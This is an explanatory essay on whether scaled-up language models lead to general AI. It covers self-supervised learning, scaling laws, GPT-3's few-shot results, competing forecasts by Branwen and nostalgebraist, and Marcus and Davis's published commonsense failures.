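# Are scaled-up language models a route to general AI, and how soon? The evidence from GPT-3, GPT-4 and their successors

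## What the argument is about: labels, raw text, reward and general AI

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The best-known language models are the GPT series from the American company OpenAI. Like nearly all modern language models, they are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number called its weight. Training a network means repeatedly making small changes to the weights so that its outputs improve. Training a network with many layers is called deep learning.

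During the 2010s deep learning became the standard way to recognise images and speech, but several leading researchers doubted that it could lead to general AI (loosely, a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can). A common complaint was that it needed huge numbers of examples labelled by hand. GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-4, released in 2023, learned mostly from unlabelled text. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple learning methods produce general intelligence when run at great enough scale on varied data, cited these models as evidence. Some of the disagreement that followed was about what the terms meant, so this section starts by defining them.

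### One sentence, four kinds of learning

The Facebook researcher Yann LeCun (2017) illustrated common sense in *A Path to AI* with a version of the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large." A reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to.

In supervised learning, a person reads the sentence and writes down that "it" means the trophy. That answer is the label. Training on many thousands of labelled sentences adjusts the system's weights until the system produces the right label for new sentences.

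In unsupervised learning, nobody labels the text. The system gets only the sentences and has to find structure in them, for instance by grouping similar ones. This is the older and broader term, and OpenAI used it for the way GPT models learn.

What GPT models do is more specific, and most researchers now call it self-supervised learning. Training shows the model "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too" and raises the probability it gives to "large". The right answer was sitting in the text all along. (Other models hide a word in the middle, "suitcase" say, and learn to fill the gap.)

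Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own replies, without giving it example answers to copy. Suppose someone asks it why the trophy won't fit, and it replies "Because the suitcase is too small." A person, a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a program that checks the reply against an answer key then scores it. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

One system can be trained in several of these ways in turn. The first GPT model, from 2018, learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, a stage called pretraining. It was then trained further on smaller labelled datasets for particular tasks, which is called fine-tuning.

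### Why both camps could claim GPT

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 0.4 in the trophy sentence. Its penalty for that token is minus the natural logarithm of 0.4, or about 0.92. Had it given "large" a probability of 0.8, the penalty would have been 0.22; at 0.01 it would have been 4.6. The loss is the average of these penalties over all $n$ tokens of a text:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

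Here $x_i$ is the token that actually came next, and everything to the right of the bar is the text before it. Now compare the usual loss for a supervised classifier, which sees $m$ inputs $x_j$, each with a label $y_j$ from a person:

$$L_{\text{labels}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j \mid x_j)$$

The two formulas have the same form: if the input is replaced with the preceding text and the label with the next token, the second becomes the first. A next-token model is a classifier with one category for each token in its vocabulary, or 50,257 categories for GPT-2 (2019). Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote both objectives a few lines apart in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT. They called the next-token objective "unsupervised" and the labelled one "supervised", though both add up log-probabilities of a target given an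 input.

The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, took the point further by treating a translation exercise as one string of tokens: an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training for translation measures loss only on the French tokens, while next-token training measures it on the whole string, so a model that predicts the whole string as well as possible must also translate as well as possible. This argument doesn't show that training can produce such a model. In preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks at once in this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

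Negrinho (2020), in *The illusion of unsupervised learning*, argued that next-token prediction is supervised, because the data already contain the supervision that training needs, even if nobody produced them for that purpose. OpenAI's researchers put "Unsupervised" in their title. Negrinho's description fits if supervision means a kind of loss function, and OpenAI's fits if it means paying people to label data. The second meaning is the one that matters for scaling, because when the text supplies its own answers, the number of training examples depends on how much text exists rather than on how many labels a laboratory can buy.

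GPT-2 learned without labels, but it would be a stretch to say that it learned without human teaching. To build its training set, Radford and colleagues kept only web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that had earned at least three "karma" points there. That left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. Some of them contained English phrases next to their French translations, which are in effect worked examples of translation.

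### What researchers had said about labels

Before GPT-3, the complaint about labels was close to a consensus, and the field's leaders made it as often as its critics. Andrew Ng, who then led the AI team at the Chinese search company Baidu, told business readers in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016) that almost all recent progress came from software that maps an input A to a simple response B. He called this software's need for data its "Achilles' heel". A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts.

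Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, had similar worries. In 2017 Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, because it depended on labelled data. Bengio said in an interview in Paperspace's *The Future of ML* that supervised training would not be enough for human-level AI, since people need far less supervision. Reinforcement learning did not clearly avoid the problem, because it too needs training signals that a human has designed, as Graves and Clancy (2019) noted in *Unsupervised learning*, written for the AI laboratory DeepMind.

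Ilya Sutskever, who later co-wrote the GPT papers, said in O'Reilly's *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* that he could not even articulate what he wanted from unsupervised learning, the alternative to training on labels. He was convinced, though, that the explanation was "right under our noses".

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was the best-known critic from outside the field's leadership. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten concerns, the first being that deep learning is "data hungry". He wrote that a person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can use the word at once, while a network works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

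It is easy to read this as one more complaint about labels, and easy then to conclude that GPT-3 refuted it. But Marcus had considered the obvious way out. He discussed systems that learn by predicting the next frame of a video, with no human labelling, and judged that they would still be data hungry and would still lack explicit variables, the stand-ins for "any number" or "any person" that let someone apply a rule to a new case. His deeper objection was about what happens outside the range of the training data. In 1997 he had trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, in binary digits, and had shown them only even numbers. They coped with some even numbers they had not met before. They failed on every odd one, turning 15 into 14, for example. (The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so nothing in the training had ever called for a 1 there.)

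For Marcus, then, a model that learns from raw text answers only the smaller part of the criticism. Whether the larger part holds depends on how such a model handles problems unlike anything in its text. He did allow that with infinite data and infinite computing power, "there might be little need for any other technique." Much of the later dispute is about how well the internet's very large but finite supply of text can substitute for infinite data.

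### LeCun's cake

LeCun told a conference in 2020 that the limits people ascribe to deep learning are really limits of supervised learning, which relies on labelled data, according to TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020). His best-known statement of this view was at NIPS 2016, the field's main annual conference, where he said that if intelligence is a cake, the bulk of it is unsupervised learning, the icing is supervised learning and the cherry on top is reinforcement learning.

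LeCun based the proportions on how much information each kind of training provides. He estimated that a reward gives a system a few bits for some of its attempts, and that a human label gives 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predicting the hidden part of an input, such as the coming frames of a video, gives millions of bits, though he conceded that they are unreliable. He backed this with an argument of Hinton's. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^{9}$ seconds, so a person would need about $10^{5}$ constraints per second to pin down all those connections. Only the senses, not parents or teachers, supply information at that rate.

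By this measure, text provides much less information than video. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry at most about 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, 50,257), and a full window of 1,024 tokens can carry at most about 16,000. That is a little above the top of LeCun's range for labels and well below the millions of bits he gives for video. But text was plentiful and cost almost nothing per example.

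Researchers in reinforcement learning objected to LeCun's comparison of their field to the cherry on a cake. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts that a group at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed the picture again in 2017 alongside a method that learns from failed attempts by treating whatever the system achieved as if it had been the goal. If the system can learn from every attempt, the few bits of feedback LeCun described add up over many attempts.

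In February 2019 LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in the recipe. He told the 2020 conference that the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning", as the two formulas show. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), which LeCun wrote with his colleague Ishan Misra, called the older term misleading because this kind of training uses far more feedback than either labels or rewards provide. LeCun and Misra also explained why the method had worked so much better for language than for vision. A model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary because the list is finite, but there is no such list of all the frames that might come next in a video.

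### Three questions, and what they have to do with dates

By 2019, then, LeCun's forecast about what machines should learn from was coming true in text. How far that would carry them is a different matter, and it divides into three questions that the later cases answer separately:

1. Does the loss keep falling as models, data and computing power grow?
2. Does a lower loss bring general abilities?
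3. Is prediction enough, or must developers add reward, experience of the world or a different design?

GPT-2 gave an early hint that the loss falls as models grow. Radford and colleagues trained four models, the largest about 13 times the size of the smallest, and tested them on Wikipedia articles kept out of the training data. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity fell from 37.5 for the smallest model to 17.5 for the largest, and even the largest could still have learned more from its training text. The trend supported the scaling camp, though it rested on only four models.

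The same researchers speculated that a model with enough capacity will learn to perform the tasks that its text demonstrates, because doing so helps it predict the text. Their largest model scored 55 out of 100 on a test of answering questions about a passage. It matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples.

A model's loss can fall whether its reasoning has improved greatly or not at all, so reasoning has to be tested separately. This is because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens need no reasoning. Imagine a 1,000-token story in which a single word depends on working out that the trophy was too large. A model that raises the probability it gives the correct word from 50% to 95% lowers its average loss by only about 0.0006. A model that gets slightly better at punctuation could lower its loss by more.

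LeCun was right about the importance of self-supervised learning, but he did not think that predicting text was enough. In his lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) said that self-supervised learning "has taken over the world" and that models which produce one token after another cannot approach human-level intelligence. He thought their grasp of the world and their ability to plan were too limited, and that most human knowledge is not verbal. His own design, which LeCun (2025) still advocated, predicts abstract representations of the world instead of every detail.

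The answers matter for dates because they determine what a forecast depends on. If the loss keeps falling, abilities follow and prediction is enough, then general AI arrives when somebody can afford a big enough training run, and trends in spending, chips and data give at least a rough year. If models also need training with reward, the date also depends on how many kinds of work a person or program can reliably score. If some basic idea is missing, the trends are of little use, because nobody can predict when it will be discovered. Ng held this last view in 2016, when he accepted that a breakthrough might come but saw "no clear path yet" to higher levels of intelligence.

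Forecasts of when general AI will arrive also depend on how it is defined, and definitions differ. Marcus described artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the point at which machines show "a human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems". Under the definition based on intellectual work, a system only has to do the work, even if it needed a vast number of examples to learn it. LeCun rejects the term AGI because human intelligence is itself quite specialised, as he said in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and he prefers "advanced machine intelligence". His benchmarks are often physical, such as clearing the dinner table, which he pointed out any ten-year-old can learn in one go. A machine could do most of the world's desk work and still fail that test, so two forecasters who agree about everything the technology will do may still give dates decades apart.

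## GPT-3 in 2020: new tasks from unlabelled text

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The two models had nearly the same design and training objective, so GPT-3 was a fairly clean test of what more scale could add.

The main finding of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) was that GPT-3 could often manage a new task when given 10 to 100 examples in its input, and sometimes when given one or none. Until then, getting a language model to do a particular task well had usually required fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

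### How OpenAI trained it

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to the full 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens of text. Because the amount of text was the same, differences between the models showed the effect of size.

The computing bill is easy to work out. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the calculations that adjust the weights bring the total to three times that. Six operations per parameter per token gives:

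$$6 \times (1.75\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) \approx 3.15\times10^{23}$$

That is about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second, so one such machine would have needed about ten years.

About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from books, English Wikipedia and an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked pages that had trained GPT-2. Human judgement shaped this text, as it had GPT-2's, and the paper's acknowledgements thank the people who upvoted the Reddit-linked pages. To clean up Common Crawl, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled their better sources, and kept mostly those. They also repeated text they rated highly, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but using less than half of the filtered Common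 Crawl.

### A task written into the prompt

Few-shot learning means doing a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In one of OpenAI's tests, the researchers took a common word, moved some letters from the front to the back, and asked for the original. A prompt for this task could look like this:

```
Move the letters back to make a word.
pleap = apple
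therwea = weather
dengar = garden
ketmar =
```

GPT-3 treats this like any other text and predicts what comes next. If it has picked up the pattern, the most likely continuation is "market", which is also the answer. The model retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is gone. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples.

On this test GPT-3 scored 3.7% with an instruction alone, 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with a hundred. Rotated words are presumably rare on the web, so the researchers thought GPT-3 really was learning the task from the prompt, though they couldn't be certain. (None of the eight models could spell a word backwards.)

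Examples must serve a different purpose on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. It got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Knowing the answer to one trivia question doesn't help with the next, so the examples can only have shown what sort of answer was wanted, and the facts came from pretraining. Even without examples, GPT-3 did better than T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on labelled questions, which got 50.1%. GPT-3 did less well on Natural Questions, a similar test with more detailed questions about Wikipedia. Its best score there was 29.9%, while a fine-tuned version of T5 had reached 36.6%.

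Brown and colleagues also ran a test very close to Marcus's "schmister" example of learning a new word from its definition. They gave GPT-3 definitions of five invented words, and it wrote a plausible sentence for each. It also formed a past tense for "to screeg" (to swing a sword at something), though it spelled it oddly, as "screeghed". Five sentences from one session are weak evidence, but they count against the complaint as Marcus worded it.

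GPT-3 greatly reduced the need for labels, but a version of the complaint still holds because the model required an extremely large amount of data. It needed few examples of each new task only because it had already been trained on 300 billion tokens. At the paper's rate of about 0.7 words per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need around 1,600 years to read that much.

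### Arithmetic, and tasks at the level of guessing

Performance differed most sharply between model sizes on arithmetic. The researchers wrote 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. The table shows few-shot scores for the two largest models.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | about 50% | 98.9% |
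| 3-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| 3-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| 5-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |
| 2-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | under 10% | 21.3% |

GPT-3 could have memorised sums from the web, so the researchers searched the training text for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer.

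Still, a system that had fully learned the rule for addition wouldn't fall from 100% accuracy at two digits to about 10% at five. Marcus's networks that failed on odd numbers had similar trouble applying a rule beyond familiar cases. The sceptical essay *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argued more generally that models like GPT-3 mostly interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between examples. Such a network can match the curve $y = x^2$ between its training points and still go wrong beyond them. Some of GPT-3's errors arose because its tokens cut long numbers into awkward pieces. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) noted that writing the numbers with commas made five-digit addition markedly more accurate.

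GPT-3 did worst when it had to compare two pieces of text. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, and none of the phrasings the researchers tried worked. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets 33%. GPT-3 scored about 37%, 34% and 40% on its three rounds. On the third round, it closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system, and the smaller models were all at chance. One explanation the researchers offered was that GPT-3 only processes text from left to right, while many fine-tuned models of the time processed it in both directions.

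### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training text may include the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training text, and tried to remove the matching passages. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They found the bug only after training, and training the model again would have cost too much.

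"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how much overlap between the tests and the training text affected GPT-3's scores. It compared GPT-3's score on each full test with its score on a "clean" version, which left out any question that overlapped with the training text, usually by 8 to 13 words in a row. On a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were flagged as possibly contaminated, but most scores hardly changed. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.3% on the clean questions and 71.2% on all of them.

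Many of the overlaps were harmless. More than 90% of the questions in three reading tests were suspect because their passages were in the training text, but in the cases the researchers inspected, they found no questions or answers alongside the passages. The overlap was more serious for the Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles like the trophy sentence. GPT-3 scored 88% to 90% on the original 273, and 132 of those were in its training data in another format. Its clean score was only slightly lower. On Winogrande, a harder set with no detected overlap, GPT-3 scored 77.7% and people scored 94%.

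The check could miss the effect of memorising in two ways. The clean questions might happen to be easier, which would hide it, although the researchers thought this unlikely because so many scores barely changed. The check also looks for matching runs of words, so it misses paraphrased questions. Even so, it makes it hard to dismiss GPT-3's results as memorised answers, especially on arithmetic and invented words.

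### The scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a bigger model would be better. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a language model's loss falls along a power law as its size, its data or its computing power grows. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. The shape of the network hardly mattered within wide limits. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of data, and enough of everything else, the loss follows

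$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L(D) \propto D^{-0.095}$$

according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so it buys a 5% improvement. Doubling the data buys about 6%. Each improvement costs twice as much as the one before, but the returns are steady, and a laboratory can predict them before it spends the money.

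Based on the law, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that as computing power $C$ grows, model size should increase in proportion to $C^{0.73}$ and data in proportion to $C^{0.27}$. Ten times the computing power should then go into a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 follows this advice, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recommendation in 2022, and notes that it is still unclear why loss follows a power law at all.

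GPT-3 extended the trend by another factor of a hundred in computing power, with at most a slight bend. This supports the view that the loss keeps falling as computing power grows.

It is harder to tell whether a lower loss brings general abilities, but GPT-3's results on LAMBADA provided some evidence. This test measures whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them, while the best earlier score was 68.0%. Before these results, critics had pointed out that doubling the size of a leading model had gained only 1.5 points on the test, and concluded that adding hardware and data was not the way forward.

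### Branwen's argument for scale

Branwen saw GPT-3 as early evidence for the scaling hypothesis. He expected more sophisticated behaviour to appear as models grew, because such behaviour is the easiest way left to reduce the loss.

His reasoning goes through what a model has to learn as its loss falls. He used bits per character, and meant the figures only as illustrations:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
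|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | Letter frequencies and the spacing of words |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Word order, so that sentences start to make sense |
| 1–2 | Pronouns and genre; a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | His figure for people |

The gains are large and quick at first, then tiny. Suppose one model picks "he" or "she" at random for a character called Janelle and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice, but the difference is one letter in a long sentence, worth less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimates that remembering whether a character is alive or dead is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

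Branwen drew a hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic as in the trophy story. Once a model has mastered spelling, grammar and common facts, fixing its remaining errors takes reasoning, so "the last bits are deepest". A model that could predict every kind of text as well as a person, from a maths lesson to a dinner party full of schemers, would have to understand what it was predicting.

Branwen argued that a larger model wouldn't just memorise more. A list of sums takes less room in a network than a method for adding, until the training text contains so many sums that the list becomes larger than the method. On this account, a large enough model with enough text switches from the list to the method. That would fit the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic, though the test scores alone can't confirm it.

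Branwen himself had doubted this argument, writing "It feels too much like a magic trick." The argument shows that a model with a low enough loss would be intelligent, but not that anyone could build one. Reasoning might show up so faintly in text that learning it would take more text than exists. The model might have to be larger by a factor with a hundred zeros. Or it might use all its extra capacity to store more facts. He changed his mind after GPT-3 because a training run costing a few million dollars had already produced arithmetic and few-shot learning, so the next steps looked affordable.

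### What a thousand times more computing power would buy

To see how far this could go, Branwen used a formula for loss in terms of computing power, in petaflop/s-days:

$$L(C) = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute, the predicted loss is $2.57 \times 3640^{-0.048} \approx 1.73$. With a thousand times more compute, it falls by 28%, to about 1.24. Branwen put GPT-2's loss at 3.3, so he concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved it. He asked what another 30% reduction would bring if halving the loss had brought so many new abilities, and said that neither he nor anyone else knew.

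The apparent halving probably comes from comparing different units. Branwen got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10, so that figure is in bits. The formula appears to give nats, which use natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and the drop to 1.73 is about 25%. Even that percentage is rough, because the two numbers come from different collections of text.

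A second check doesn't depend on the units. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion parameters, was close to GPT-2's size and took 27.5 petaflop/s-days to train. GPT-3 took 132 times as much. Since $132^{-0.048} \approx 0.79$, the formula predicts that the loss falls by about 21%. By the same formula, halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much computation.

This helps Branwen's case in one way, because GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller fall in loss than he thought. But it undermines his comparison with people. A loss of 1.73 nats is 2.5 bits per token, and a token is roughly four characters, so GPT-3's loss was about 0.6 bits per character. That is below the 0.7 he gave for humans, yet GPT-3 was plainly not reasoning at a human level. Perhaps the texts are too different to compare. Or perhaps a model can predict text better than people on average because it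 has learned more names and stock phrases, while still doing worse on the few words that take thought. If so, a model could reach the human average without having learned the deepest bits.

Branwen also made a rough guess at a date. If GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a person, he calculated, human-level prediction would need 2.2 million times its computing power, at a cost of around $10 trillion in 2020. Costs that halved every 16 months would bring this down to about $1 billion by 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and one problem with it is that a pure power law falls towards zero, while no model can predict text perfectly. A formula from 2022, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes, adds a floor:

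$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because writers are partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. As the loss approaches $E$, each doubling reduces it by less than the simple power law predicts.

### The limits that OpenAI's researchers expected

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, were more cautious than Branwen. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and that GPT-3 might already be running into them. One problem is that the training objective gives every token equal weight, so a misplaced comma can be penalised as heavily as a wrong drug dose. Another is that a useful assistant has to act towards a goal, and prediction is an awkward substitute for that. The model also had not been trained on video or physical interaction with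 the world. The researchers had noticed that it struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. Marcus and Ernest Davis soon collected failures of this sort.

OpenAI's researchers suggested three remedies: learning from people what the objective should be, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (which became central to the leading models from 2024), and adding images. They proposed to keep the language model and add to it, whereas LeCun wanted a different design. They concluded only that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems.

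### A forecast of disappointment

One of the most detailed replies to Branwen came from a blogger who had spent years with these models and whose automated Tumblr account had written some 80,000 posts. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

1. The loss will keep falling as laboratories add computing power and data.
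2. It could fall all the way to the floor set by the unpredictability of text.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

He accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. He predicted that larger models would be very useful and would automate routine language work, but that they "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". He expected them to stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little to come of it.

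His best argument was that a few-shot score depends both on whether the model can do the task and on whether it can identify the task from the prompt. GPT-3 can't have learned French from a few dozen translated sentences, yet adding them to the prompt raised its translation scores. Another blogger, janus, had looked at the failures and found that without examples GPT-3 often printed a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation. In a comment on the post, janus added that GPT-3 sorted a list of five numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt in the style of Python documentation.

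This explains the results on translation and TriviaQA well. It explains the results on rotated words less well, because GPT-3 had probably had little training on them. But even there, about half of the gain came from the first example, which does the most to make the task clear.

He also compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, and a fine-tuned BERT-Large averaged 69.0. Either few-shot prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little.

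After years of reading samples, he leaned towards the second view. Larger models seemed to him to go on for longer before breaking down, but to break down just as badly. In one GPT-3 plot summary, the wizard Dumbledore is killed and later turns up in the hospital wing. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make this kind of mistake, but less often.

janus replied that going on for longer can amount to a new ability. Take a task that needs 100 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time completes the task with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Steady progress on single tokens turns into a sudden jump on the whole task. nostalgebraist said he hadn't thought of this, and suggested that it might explain the jump in arithmetic. It's a serious problem for his forecast, because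 most valuable intellectual work takes many steps.

### How the two forecasts fared

Branwen was right that scaling would continue. In October 2020 he complained that nobody outside OpenAI had built a model close to GPT-3's size. When he wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022, Google, DeepMind and Facebook all had large models, and he saw no bend in the scaling curves. He had also asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 would start a race towards huge models that learn from text, video and robotics, and that could then be the base for agents trained by reward on thousands of tasks, such as coding. The answer in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." That success came from combining scale with reward, as OpenAI's researchers had also recommended, so it doesn't show that raw text alone would have been enough.

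Some of his 2022 predictions failed. He expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important mistake, because ChatGPT's success led them to rush to offer that access. He graded his own predictions, and his central claim was hard to get wrong because he never said in 2020 what larger models would be able to do.

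nostalgebraist took the bigger risk, and his forecast has done worse. He had begun to qualify it by the time he published the draft, with a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests, showed some abilities improving suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. He was right that larger models would be very useful for everyday language work. He was wrong that little would come of their abstract reasoning, since by 2026 language models were proving open problems in mathematics. Their developers had trained those models with reward as well as on text, so a narrower version of his forecast could still be true: that predicting more text, with nothing added, makes a model more reliable without making it smarter in any new way. Testing that version requires larger base models, which have had pretraining and nothing else.

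## The failures critics listed, and what later models did with them

Marcus tested language models more directly than the benchmarks did. He made up short everyday situations, had the models continue them, and published the continuations that went wrong. Supporters of scaling later ran the same prompts on newer models and found many of the failures gone. The newer models differed from the old ones in more than size, so scale alone may not explain the apparent improvement in reasoning.

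### Cookies, grape juice and a doorway

In January 2020 Marcus published an essay on GPT-2 that included examples of its failures. Given "I have four plates and put one cookie on each", the model put the total at 24. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg" by claiming fluent English. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted nine of these failures in *My Bet* (2022), along with Marcus's conclusion. GPT-2 had no built-in knowledge of language or the world, so Marcus treated it as a test of the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns from experience. He judged that the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

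GPT-3 came out four months later. OpenAI did not give Marcus access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the next set of prompts for him and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six failures, each meant to show a different gap.

In the best-known example, you add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell the mixture because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis pointed out that the web has plenty of cranberry-grape recipes. They thought GPT-3 produced that ending because it often follows phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "so you drink it". A person would have asked whether the two juices were dangerous together.

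Another prompt tested physical reasoning. In it, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but "the dining room table is wider than the doorway". GPT-3's solution was to remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take away the top half. The obvious answers are to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. A third prompt, meant to test knowledge of social norms, described a lawyer with stained trousers. In GPT-3's continuation, the lawyer went to court in a bathing suit.

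From these cases Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to one another but nothing about the world, and that it is "not a reliable interpreter of the world". In the same article, they rewrote the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This point supports the claim about reliability well, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that GPT-3 knew nothing about the world, since something in the model had to favour the right answer once the question was clear.

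### The prompts that went uncounted

Marcus and Davis also published their full results, which few critics or enthusiasts did at the time. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) lists 157 tests on about 80 prompts, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers they called flawed.

Marcus and Davis explain on the same page how they chose the prompts. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that got a reasonable answer. They kept no record of how many they dropped. If GPT-3 could handle 90% of everyday situations, someone who tried 800 of them and kept only the failures would end up with 80 prompts, about as many as Marcus and Davis had. If it failed half the time, 160 tries would be enough. The list would look much the same either way, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed. Marcus and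 Davis acknowledge this, calling their totals "essentially meaningless".

AI Dungeon had failed every prompt kept after the screening, yet GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the tests. So one failure on a prompt did not mean that a closely related system would fail it too.

Marcus and Davis ran most prompts at temperature 0 and again at 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into choosing the next token, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. For the table prompt, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door at temperature 0, but at 0.7 it proposed taking the table apart, which they marked as a success. For a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it failed at 0.7, where it drifted into describing the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. It succeeded at temperature 0, where it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. In both cases the article printed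 only the failure.

Marcus and Davis also marked some answers harshly, given that GPT-3 was trained to continue text. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued the story by having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

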